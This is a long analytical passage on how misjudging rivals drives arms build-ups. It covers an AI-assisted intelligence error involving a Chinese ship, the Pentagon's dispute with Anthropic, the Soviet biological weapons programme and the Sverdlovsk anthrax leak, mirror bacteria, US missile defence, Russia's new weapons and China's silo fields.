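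### The report about a Chinese ship

Another incident in the same war is more relevant to misjudgement between nuclear powers. In September 2026 CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East that spring because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* recounts that an analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard report.

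The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were getting ready. Officials then looked more closely at the analyst's report, discovered how it was produced, and stopped the operation. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no common standard for catching them.

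If the account is accurate, a flaw in a new technology led commanders to misjudge what a nuclear rival was doing. As with the Soviet alarm of 1983, a person caught the error before anyone acted on it. One source said the incident "almost started a war", but that assumes China would have responded to a boarding with force, and nobody can know whether it would have. The evidence comes from four anonymous people. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

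The link to rivalry is weaker. Hegseth's January memorandum on the AI race had ordered the department to give its three million personnel leading AI models. But CNN could not establish whether the analyst used a government chatbot or a commercial one, so the order may have had nothing to do with the analyst's use of a chatbot.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use while its model, Claude, was being used to help plan strikes. The company refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the model for any lawful purpose and declared the company a national security risk.

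The dispute is partly about who decides when a technology is ready. A supplier knows its model's weaknesses better than most of its customers do, but nobody elected it to set the rules of war, and it can't see the classified settings where the military uses the model. The supplier's objection did little to slow the Pentagon, which on 1 May raised the number of companies whose advanced models it allowed on its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon did not expand its capacity to evaluate the models accordingly.

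Giving up Claude was harder than the ban suggested, although Michael said it had not been difficult. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that the Air Force told contractors in July to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, then suspended the order within a month. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects American networks, kept using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws. A former official said that shutting it down would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". The remark is a clear example of the fear of falling behind, although it concerned hacking tools and not weapons that select targets.

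A Pentagon official also said the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini model within four days of its commercial release. Four days is very little time for operational testing, which matters much more if staff use the model to assess a ship's cargo than if they use it to draft letters. The official did not say what they use it for.

### Evidence from a war that outsiders cannot inspect

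Nearly everyone who describes these systems has an interest in how they appear. Manufacturers want to sell drones, armies want to look both advanced and careful, and each side wants its enemy to look reckless. Videos from Ukraine mostly show hits, because units rarely publish their misses. Israel did not let foreign journalists enter Gaza independently for most of the war there. A dozen articles about Minab can rely on the same few officials, so repeated reports add less evidence than they seem to.

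Physical evidence is more reliable. Satellite images can show when a wall was built, and they established that the Minab school was separate from the base years before the strike. Investigators can identify a missile from its fragments, and engineers can examine the computer in a recovered drone. This evidence can't show what a program displayed to an officer or how long the officer looked at it.

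Official inquiries can fill this gap, but they don't always do it well. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait on the second day of the war, and the Army's review found that "every effort" had been made to prevent deaths. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that more than 50 of the review's nearly 400 pages were blank, and that its conclusion conflicts with some of the soldiers' sworn statements it contains. The Minab report could have similar gaps. It could settle what Maven contributed only if it included the system's records of who opened the target, what the screen showed and when each reviewer approved it.

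## The Soviet biological weapons programme and biotechnology rivalry today

A laboratory that develops biological weapons can look much like one that develops vaccines. The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while belonging to a treaty that banned such weapons, and outsiders knew little about it until a senior scientist defected in 1989. The KGB falsely told the programme's scientists that the United States was secretly doing the same. The case is mainly evidence of how states can arm themselves in response to a threat they have misjudged, though historians disagree about how much the false belief mattered.

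### A treaty without inspections

The United States announced the end of its offensive biological programme in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain, which had also given up its programme, had already proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, and the United States now supported the idea. The British draft covered research and provided for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

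The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, make or keep disease agents and toxins in kinds or amounts that have no peaceful justification. The same bacterial culture can therefore be legal or illegal depending on what its owners intend to do with it. Since 1987 members have been expected to send each other annual declarations about relevant activities, but no international body verifies them. The US State Department (2025) counted just over 110 declarations in 2024, when the convention had 186 members.

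### Why the Soviet Union expanded its programme

The Soviet programme began in 1928. Leitenberg dates the decision to expand it massively to the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention, so Soviet leaders signed in bad faith. The expanded programme had 40 to 50 facilities, run by the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and by a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

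Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for a history of the programme published in 2012. The KGB had briefed all the interviewees who worked in the programme's secret laboratories that the United States was developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do so too. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, examines who believed this. A secret Soviet decree of August 1967 had called for preparations to match the American programme, which was real at the time. After 1969, Soviet officials wrongly refused to accept that the American programme had ended.

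In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a group of four Soviet officials on a visit to former American weapons laboratories that were being converted to cancer research. He complained about the "superficiality" of the visit. The Soviet theory was that the Americans had moved the work to universities and companies, and touring an empty army laboratory could not disprove that. But Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers knew this theory was false and may not have passed this on. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals get money for projects they wanted.

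### The American deception

The United States may have encouraged the mistake. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they had a double agent report that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. The White House's National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year. The false reports reached Moscow while Soviet leaders were deciding whether to expand their own programme.

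Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history says the deception may have led to the great expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the book, says only that the deception may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. By 2014 Leitenberg had concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that the deception had no effect on the decision to violate the convention.

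He also notes that Central Committee papers obtained in 2006 contain no mention of the false reports. This is weak evidence, because the papers date from 1986 to 1992, at least fifteen years after the decision. His interviews are stronger evidence, though officials who had been fooled might not have known it or wanted to admit it. The deception probably gave supporters of the programme another argument but did not create the demand for it.

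### What the scientists and generals stood to gain

Much of that demand came from two men. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a brilliant and politically ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body. He wanted money to help Soviet biology catch up with the West. It was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and the state had suppressed the teaching of genetics for decades.

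In 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov reportedly wrote to the Central Committee that the Soviet Union had to apply the new biotechnology to weapons. He modelled his letter on one from 1938 in which a physicist urged Stalin to acquire nuclear weapons. Colleagues said he remarked that nobody would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is not sure that Ovchinnikov said this, but it fits several scientists' view that he had no personal interest in weapons and used them to gain funds and influence.

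The other man was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military side of the programme. In the late 1960s some of his colleagues thought the programme was useless now that the Soviet Union had a large nuclear arsenal, and the high command reportedly considered closing it. The claim that the United States had a secret programme based on genetic engineering was a strong argument for keeping it. Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, disliked military questions and left most of them to the defence ministry, so few people outside the ministry could challenge the claim.

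Ovchinnikov and Smirnov needed an American threat to make their case, so both their interests and the false belief drove the programme, but their interests seem to have been the stronger cause. When the programme began in 1928, no other country had one. Soviet intelligence never located the American programme it was supposed to be matching, yet the work went on for two decades. It continued even as the Cold War was ending. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close it, without success. Yeltsin promised in 1992 to abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge, but they kept their posts.

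Rivalry still contributed to the decision. The Soviet Union really was behind in biology, and former military planners told historians that they developed most new systems in reaction to American ones. Zilinskas also lists the balance of forces with the United States and China among the reasons for the decision. Without a rival, Ovchinnikov would probably have had to seek funding for medicines instead of weapons.

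The evidence for these judgements is thin. Every Soviet document from the time of the decision remains classified, and most of the people who have talked worked for Biopreparat and lacked the clearance to know how leaders decided. Even the defector who described Ovchinnikov's letter had only heard about it from friends.

If the false belief did help the programme to grow, the case is evidence that misjudging a rival can lead a state to arm. But it doesn't support the claim that fielding weapons too early causes such misjudgement, because no new weapon had malfunctioned or entered service too early. The misjudgement came from distrust, deliberate deception and officials who benefited from it.

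### Sverdlovsk, April 1979

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a Soviet city of 1.2 million people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city.

Some of the facts fit the meat story. Anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before 1917, and animals south of the city died of it that spring. In 1988 Soviet doctors told audiences in the United States that 96 people had fallen ill, 79 from eating meat and 17 through the skin, and that 64 had died. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had reviewed the American intelligence reports and doubted that a leak was the cause. He and other American scientists found the doctors' account plausible but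 wanted more evidence.

Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues were able to investigate the Sverdlovsk outbreak in 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they used gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, interviews with families, and a list of 68 dead whose relatives had received compensation (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994). They removed three people from the list because preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man. This gave 66 deaths and 11 survivors, or 77 cases in total. The official account had therefore been almost right about the death toll and false mainly about the cause.

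The researchers then mapped where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of them fell within a narrow strip about 4 km long that ran south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. This count includes three who were mapped to their homes because they worked elsewhere. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km away.

Five patients who neither lived nor worked in that part of the city made it possible to determine the date. They were reservists who had attended classes at an army base next to Compound 19, and the classes began on Monday 2 April. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, when it came from the north for most of the day. Fewer than 2% of wind reports from the rest of the month showed it blowing from that direction.

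Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from Compound 19 on 2 April 1979. The victims fell ill along a line downwind of the military laboratory, which contaminated meat can't easily explain, and autopsies showed that they had inhaled the anthrax. By the time the study appeared, Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief during the outbreak, had been quoted as saying the KGB admitted that military work was the cause.

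The study did not establish what had gone wrong inside the compound. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter and that staff soon noticed the mistake. He worked for a different part of the programme, so his account may be second-hand.

Doctors confirmed anthrax only on 11 April, nine days after the release. At least 21 people had died by the end of that day, according to the dates in Meselson and colleagues' list of cases. Officials burned meat at checkpoints and put up posters warning people about uninspected meat, while the military took little or no part in the medical response. If the facility knew about the leak, telling the city's doctors at once could have let them start antibiotics sooner and might have saved some of the victims.

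The Sverdlovsk accident shows that a secret weapons programme can kill the citizens it is meant to protect. It doesn't show that rivalry made anyone hurry, since workers in any factory can forget a filter. After the accident, the Soviet Union closed the production plant but continued the programme, moving the plant's work to Kazakhstan. In January 1984, the United States formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention. Although its suspicions were correct this time, it did not restart its own weapons programme.

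### Why defensive research can look offensive

Officials at Compound 19 later said that in 1979 they had been working on a better anthrax vaccine. That sounded plausible because defensive laboratories also need dangerous organisms to test vaccines, treatments and detectors, and their researchers may want to know what an enemy could do with them. Governments also have honest reasons to keep this work secret, since publishing the gaps in their defences would help an attacker. To an outsider, a defensive laboratory can therefore look like a weapons programme, since both may have guarded buildings and scientists who do not publish.

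Suppose 40 countries each have one secret biological defence laboratory, and four of these laboratories hide weapons work. An intelligence agency looks for a warning sign, such as unexplained new construction, that appears at 90% of the weapons sites and 30% of the purely defensive ones. On average, it will find the sign at 3.6 weapons sites and 10.8 defensive ones, so only a quarter of the suspicious laboratories will be hiding weapons work. These numbers are invented, but most suspicious laboratories will be purely defensive whenever such laboratories are much more common and the sign is not very specific.

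A rival can misread published research. In 1970 an American army journal published an article speculating about a new kind of biological weapon. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov almost certainly saw it. In the Soviet Union, such an article would nearly always have meant that the government approved of the idea, so Soviet officers probably mistook the author's speculation for American policy.

Visits can settle some doubts about whether a site still does weapons work. In the 1990s, American and European aid programmes gave outsiders access to former Biopreparat sites, where they could see that the work had become civilian. Russia agreed with the United States and Britain in September 1992 to open its military sites too, but talks on how to do this had collapsed by 1996. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, who could not know whether weapons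 work continued there.

In 2022 Russia in turn accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, which had received American money for disease control. Russia asked the UN Security Council to investigate, but only Russia and China voted in favour.

### What the United States alleges, and the replies

The State Department's April 2025 report, which covers 2024, makes allegations against four countries. The allegations range from a firm statement that a weapons programme exists to a concern about research that might have a military use.

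| Country | What the State Department concludes | What the country says |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | It has an offensive programme and is violating the convention | The Soviet programme was purely defensive, and there is nothing new to declare |
| North Korea | It has an offensive programme and is violating the convention | It had nothing relevant to report in 1990, and it has sent no declaration since |
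| Iran | It has not given up its intention to do research for offensive purposes | It has no biological defence programme but has done "some defensive studies" |
| China | Its toxin research raises concerns, and it has not shown that it destroyed an earlier weapons programme | It complies with the convention and has never had an active weapons programme |

The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, includes China's denial in its list of declared and alleged programmes. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) also says in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that China has always favoured a complete ban.

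The public evidence for these allegations is uneven. The strongest case is against Russia, which inherited a real programme, keeps its military sites closed and has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet work. The report also mentions costly renovations at an institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, that once developed weapons. The renovations show that Russia values the institute, but defensive research would need them just as much. The State Department admits that it finds it hard to tell whether Iran's work is permitted or prohibited. It may have better classified evidence, which outsiders can't judge.

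American intelligence agencies have both underestimated and overestimated foreign biological weapons programmes. They knew little about the Soviet programme in the 1970s, when it was growing fastest. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they reported an active programme there, but investigators later found none.

### Competition with China and the possible role of AI

Most of today's rivalry in biotechnology is industrial, and much of it is public. In *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (April 2025), the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which the US Congress created, warned that China was quickly gaining dominance after making biotechnology a priority for twenty years. It said the United States had about three years to act to avoid a setback from which it might never recover. The commission asked for at least $15 billion over five years and simpler regulation to bring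 products to market faster.

This is clear evidence that American advisers fear falling behind, but it is not evidence that either country is neglecting safety or building weapons. Like Ovchinnikov, the commission used a rival's progress to ask for research money. But it did so in public, where critics could check its argument, and it was not asking for a banned weapon. Simplifying regulation can remove needless paperwork or useful checks, so its effect on safety would depend on which rules Congress changed.

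The State Department's report of the same month gives a less impressive picture of China, saying that it probably can't make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation. Both assessments may be right, since a country can lead in some parts of an industry and depend on imports in others. But someone who read only one would get a very different idea of how far ahead or behind China is than someone who read only the other.

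The same report has only one sentence on China's use of AI for biological weapons, which says that China "probably is capable" of using publicly available tools to advance such work. The Washington Times (2025) turned this guarded estimate of capability into a claim about current activity, reporting that China's military "is using" AI as part of its research. Officials who read only the news story could misjudge China even if no new technology had failed.

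In principle, AI could help a state programme search the scientific literature, analyse data and choose experiments. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, names AI and gene editing among the advances that are widening the range of possible biological weapons. A state has laboratories and trained staff who could act on AI's suggestions, but because it has them, it may need those suggestions less than an amateur would. The State Department gives no example of a state that has made a weapon with AI's help.

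The Soviet record also suggests that scientific knowledge is only part of what a state needs to build effective biological weapons. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its peak and still failed to perfect some of its delivery systems. AI can serve defence too, by helping to design vaccines or detect outbreaks, although a suspicious rival could interpret that work as preparation for an attack. The published evidence is not good enough to show whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

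### The call not to build mirror bacteria

Scientists have called for restraint on at least one dangerous technology that does not yet exist, mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be an artificial organism made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might evade both the immune defences of people, animals and plants and the natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check.

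They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would not be dangerous, and that funders refuse to support the attempt. They thought building one would take at least a decade. Some of them had earlier worked towards mirror cells, so they were giving up their own line of research.

The scientists who assessed mirror bacteria looked for the main failure mode before anyone had a product to test, which is the reverse of premature deployment. They had to rely on reasoning and on experiments with separate molecules, because releasing a mirror bacterium to see how it behaved might have caused the disaster they feared. Physicists had a similar problem in 1942, when they could only calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

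But restraint was unusually easy in this case. No government had announced a mirror bacteria programme, no company was about to lose a market, and an uncontrollable organism would threaten its maker as much as anyone else. In the race models, this would be a race with a shared danger and a small prize. The scientists' recommendation is also not legally binding. The case shows that researchers can stop early when they have little to gain by continuing, but it does not show that states would stop if they thought a rival was close to a decisive weapon.

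### Where biology differs from other weapons

A contagious disease can spread back to the country that released it, whereas a drone that misses its target usually does its damage in one place. Some of the former Soviet scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought that China was a likely target, and Zilinskas reasons that a contagious disease would have been a poor choice there because it could spread to neighbouring countries. The danger to the user should make states more cautious about using such weapons, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from developing them or protect the people of Sverdlovsk in peacetime.

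Testing is also more difficult. For most weapons, more operational testing before fielding reduces the danger, but for a biological weapon the testing can be the most dangerous part, because a realistic trial may start an outbreak. In the early 1970s, smallpox escaped from a Soviet open-air test on an island in the Aral Sea and infected a scientist on a research ship. She passed it to other people when the ship reached port, and some of them died.

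Outsiders may never see a biological weapon enter service. The Soviet Union kept several plants that were to start large-scale production only if its leaders expected a major war, so it had the capability without most of the weapons. Zilinskas points out that the secret programme could not deter anyone, because an enemy can't fear a weapon it does not know about. Other states also had no reason to match the programme while it stayed hidden. A biological arms race therefore depends more on what each side suspects than on what the other has built. The Soviet Union, for example, spent two decades responding to an American programme that no longer existed.

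## Missile defence, AI and the growth of nuclear forces

Weapons build-ups in response to a rival are easier to study in nuclear forces than in secret biological programmes, because satellites can photograph missile silos and governments sometimes explain why they are building them. Missile defence is the best-documented case. The United States put interceptors into service in 2004 before testing them realistically, and Russia later gave American missile defence as its reason for building several new weapons. The evidence on AI so far consists mostly of arguments about what might happen.

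### How a rival's progress raises the number of warheads needed

A state's second-strike capability depends on how many of its warheads would survive an attack and then get past the enemy's defences. Planners can estimate the result by multiplying three numbers:

warheads delivered = warheads owned × share that survives × share that penetrates

Suppose state A owns 300 warheads, expects 30% to survive an attack by state B, and expects 90% of those to get through B's defences. A then expects to deliver 81. The table shows what happens if B gets better at finding A's missiles or at shooting down A's warheads.

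| Situation | Owned | Survive | Penetrate | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's starting position | 300 | 30% | 90% | 81 |
| B learns to track A's missiles | 300 | 10% | 90% | 27 |
| A builds more to make up for the tracking | 900 | 10% | 90% | 81 |
| B builds defences instead | 300 | 30% | 45% | 41 |
| A builds more to make up for the defences | 600 | 30% | 45% | 81 |

A's planners have to estimate the survival rate because they can't measure it without a war. If they wrongly believe that B's tracking works, they will still want 900 warheads, and 243 of those would really get through after an attack. B doesn't know what A's planners assumed. It sees that A's arsenal has tripled and that, if A struck first, 810 warheads would arrive, up from 270. B could reasonably suspect that A is preparing to attack. In Richardson's equations a state reacts to the size of its rival's arsenal, but here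 A reacted to B's sensors, even if B built no new warheads.

A could also take the cheaper option of launching on warning. If it could launch 70% of its 300 missiles before B's attack landed, it would deliver 189 warheads without building more missiles. But it would then depend on its warning system never making an error like the one in 1983. A country can therefore respond to a rival by changing the readiness of its forces, which would not show up in a count of warheads.

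### The interceptors of 2004

American officials had promised too much from missile defence before. In 1961 the Army's research director testified that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of Nike Zeus, a planned system of nuclear-armed interceptors. Five years later, the Secretary of the Army said that engineers had solved "all major engineering problems" with its successor. According to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, a single site opened in North Dakota in 1975, and the United States shut it down within months because it was expensive and probably could not have stopped a large attack. A Soviet planner who believed the testimony would have had good reason to want more warheads, even though the defence never worked as promised.

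The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited both superpowers' defences so that neither could hope to attack and escape retaliation. President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. In December 2002 he ordered the Pentagon to field a defence against long-range missiles, starting in 2004. The first interceptors were placed in silos in Alaska in July 2004.

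The Pentagon had not yet put the system through operational testing. In trials in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor didn't leave its silo. The type of interceptor that the military had fielded did not hit a target until September 2006, and the military did not test one against a target with intercontinental range until May 2017. Between 1999 and 2023 the interceptors hit their targets in a little over half of about 20 attempts, under conditions much easier than those of a real attack.

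This is a clear case of premature deployment, since the military was still discovering basic faults after the weapon had entered service. Fear of North Korea, which had fired a rocket over Japan in 1998, contributed, but the United States was not trying to keep up with another country's missile defences. It justified its haste by arguing that an unreliable defence is better than none if a missile is already on its way, which is true as long as no president takes bigger risks because of it.

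By 2017 the United States had 44 of these interceptors. Suppose each has a 55% chance of hitting and crews fire four at every incoming warhead. The 44 interceptors could then engage 11 warheads. All four shots at a warhead would miss only 4% of the time if their failures were independent, though a shared design fault could make them fail together. Russia would expect to have hundreds of warheads left after an attack and could ignore the loss of 11. But China had only roughly two dozen intercontinental missiles at the end of the Cold War, according to *China's Nuclear Rise* (Wieninger, 2025). If 30% of them survived an attack, seven would be left, and even this mediocre defence might stop them all.

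### Russia's reply

Russia gave its answer in stages. Vladimir Putin called the American withdrawal a mistake in 2001 but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the treaty ended, Russia abandoned a separate agreement, START II, that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads each. Then, in March 2018, Putin presented a set of new weapons as a response to the American withdrawal and to the defences that followed it. They included:

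- Sarmat, a very large silo-based missile with several warheads;
- Avangard, a glider that manoeuvres at hypersonic speed on its way to the target;
- Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile meant to fly around defences;
- Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a nuclear warhead.

This is the best evidence available that one state's early fielding led another to arm, because the Russian president made the connection himself. There are reasons not to take him entirely at his word. He spoke less than three weeks before a presidential election. Some of the work predated the American withdrawal, since Avangard grew out of Soviet research in the 1980s on how to defeat an earlier American plan for missile defence. The interceptors in Alaska could have stopped only a handful of Russian warheads, so Russia was preparing for what American defences might become. Russia responded with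 new kinds of weapon, which a count of warheads would miss because the total fell over those years.

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a RAND study based on three workshops, describes a second motive. Around 2000, Russia expected to rely on truck-mounted missiles and to scrap the large silo-based missiles it had inherited. Russian leaders then began to fear that the United States would learn to find the trucks, so they invested in Sarmat, a large silo-based missile. Because silos can't move, a Sarmat would probably have to be launched while an attack was still under way. Large missiles with many warheads are also attractive targets. If an attacker aims two warheads at each silo, it needs only two to destroy ten warheads carried on one missile, but 20 to destroy ten warheads spread across ten missiles.

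Developing weapons to counter missile defence has itself been dangerous. On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five employees of Russia's state nuclear company, and radiation levels rose briefly in a nearby city. American officials concluded that a nuclear reaction had occurred while a crew was recovering a Burevestnik from the sea. Russia said it needed this missile because of missile defence, but had not fielded it, so the accident was not a case of premature deployment.

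In October 2025, Russia's chief of general staff reported that a Burevestnik missile had flown 14,000 km in about 15 hours, roughly the speed of an airliner. A missile that may take half a day to arrive is of little use for a surprise attack, which fits Russia's claim that it wants to be sure it can retaliate.

Other governments may still misread a weapon's purpose. Geist and Lohn think that Russia probably conceived Poseidon, then called Status-6, as a last resort for use after an American attack. When Russian television showed a slide of it in 2015, apparently on purpose, Western observers took it for a doomsday bomb. In this case the misjudgement came after Russia had responded by developing a new weapon, and it gave the West a new reason to worry.

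### Golden Dome

Until 2025, the United States said its homeland missile defence was for small attacks and that it relied on retaliation to deter Russia and China. In January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a defence against attacks by "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The project, now called Golden Dome, is to include interceptors in orbit. In May 2025, Trump put its cost at $175 billion and said it would be working by the end of his term. That month, Russia and China jointly condemned the plan as destabilising.

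Orbiting interceptors give a rival an incentive to build more missiles. Each interceptor circles the Earth and is out of reach of any given launch area most of the time. Suppose that one in 100 is close enough to reach a missile in the few minutes while its engines burn. The United States would then need 100 interceptors in orbit for each missile that China could launch at once from one area, so ten more missiles there would require another 1,000 interceptors. The ratio is only illustrative, but the attacker has the advantage unless interceptors become extremely cheap.

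New missiles and silos take years to build, so Russian and Chinese planners have to decide whether to build them before they can see how well Golden Dome works. They must rely on what American officials say the United States will have, and officials have been wrong about missile defence since 1961. An announcement may therefore be enough to provoke a response, although early fielding makes the promise more believable. Russia's Burevestnik programme began well before Golden Dome, so its October 2025 test is not evidence of such a response.

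### China's new silos

China has the fastest-growing nuclear arsenal in the world. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads. In 2020 the country began building three silo fields in its northern deserts, with 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. It is also adding 30 silos in the mountains further south for older liquid-fuelled missiles. The 350 new silos outnumber Russia's silo-based intercontinental missiles.

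Satellite photographs show the silos but not the warheads. Kristensen and colleagues' estimate of 620 warheads is close to the Pentagon's figure, which they say they cannot reproduce from the forces they can observe unless they assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos. Their table, *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), assigns 150 to the silo fields and counts another 19 for weapons that have yet to arrive. Without these 169 warheads, the total would be about 450. The Pentagon says that China has loaded more than 100 of the silos. Kristensen and colleagues saw no widespread loading in images from several commercial satellite companies, but accept that they may have missed it.

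Forecasts are even less certain. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, although it reported slower production in 2024. If China put one single-warhead missile in each of the 320 desert silos and changed nothing else, it would have about 770 warheads. To reach 1,000, it would also need more submarines, more bombers or more warheads per missile. Since 2023, the Pentagon's reports have omitted an earlier forecast of 1,500 by 2035, which seems to have come from extending a few years of growth in a straight line.

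American agencies have overestimated China's nuclear arsenal before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 the agency projected more than 460 by 2020, but in 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s. An American planner relying on these forecasts could have justified a response to an arsenal that China didn't have. But China was building slowly then, so the errors don't show that today's forecast is too high.

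In early 2024, press reports of an American intelligence assessment said that corruption in China's missile force had left some of its new silos with lids that would not open properly for a launch. Satellite images from that spring showed covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably to hide repairs. There is no public evidence that China built the silos in a hurry to match a rival. But for a time, Chinese leaders may have relied on missiles that could not be launched, while American planners treated the same silos as a threat.

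### Why China is building them

China has not explained the silos and barely acknowledges them. Its official policy is to keep its nuclear forces at the minimum level its security requires, never to use them first, and not to take part in any nuclear arms race. It has never defined that minimum level. Outsiders therefore infer its motives from what it builds, what its leaders say in private and what its specialists write.

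Missile defence is the oldest explanation for the growth of China's nuclear forces. China had about two dozen intercontinental missiles at the end of the Cold War and around eight dozen by 2021, and Wieninger thinks this growth probably reflected a fear that American defences would stop a Chinese retaliation. The arithmetic for a small arsenal supports his view. Missile defence explains China's new silo fields less well, because construction began in 2020 and the number of American interceptors had not risen since 2017. Chinese planners may have been preparing for future American defences, as Russian planners were.

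A second fear is that the missiles will be attacked before launch, perhaps with conventional weapons. The location of the silo fields is good evidence for this, since they lie deeper inside China than nearly all its other intercontinental missile bases and are out of reach of American conventional cruise missiles. A state worried only about interceptors could have put the silos almost anywhere. *What the West Misses About China's Nuclear Build-up*, an article in The Diplomat, reports that US intelligence agencies said in 2024 that China's leaders fear an American first strike.

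Hiim, Fravel and Trøan (2023) argue in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* that the changing balance of conventional forces in the region, together with new low-yield American nuclear weapons, has made Chinese specialists more afraid that the United States would use a few nuclear weapons during a war. If they are right, a change in conventional forces can lead to a nuclear build-up even if neither side has altered its nuclear plans.

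The political explanation for China's nuclear build-up begins with Xi Jinping. Nineteen days after taking power in 2012, he told the generals in charge of China's missiles that their force was a "pillar of our status as a great power", according to an internal summary of the speech quoted in the Japan Times (2024). He also told them to prepare for military intervention by "a powerful enemy", so he evidently had both status and security in mind. The China specialist Tong Zhao thinks the build-up came largely from a belief that Chinese weakness was inviting American assertiveness, according to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*. On this view, the warheads are meant to make Washington less confident, and China can't determine how many are enough by calculating how many would survive an attack.

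Zhao also says that many senior Chinese officials and experts do not know what the government's nuclear strategy is. This weakens part of the evidence for the other explanations, because Hiim and colleagues base their account on Chinese-language debates. If many of the specialists in those debates were guessing, their writings are better evidence of what Chinese experts fear than of why Xi approved the silos.

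American commanders link China's nuclear build-up to Taiwan. Reuters' *China Nuclear Forces Expanding Rapidly* (2025) reports that General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that the build-up was driven by Xi's order that the military be ready to seize Taiwan by 2027. Christopher Sharman of the US Naval War College told The Cipher Brief that a stronger Chinese arsenal would make the United States think twice before intervening. China may also have noticed that NATO did not send troops to fight Russia in Ukraine. But many of the silos will probably not be fully operational by 2027, and a general asking Congress for money has a reason to describe an opponent's weapons as preparation for war.

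China probably had several of these motives at once, as Kristensen and colleagues believe. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a less interventionist foreign policy, attributes the build-up partly to missile defence and partly to American nuclear doctrine and worsening relations. It thinks China wants a secure second strike and freedom from coercion over Taiwan, and is not trying to outnumber the United States. A Chinese arsenal of 1,500 warheads would still be less than half the size of the American stockpile.

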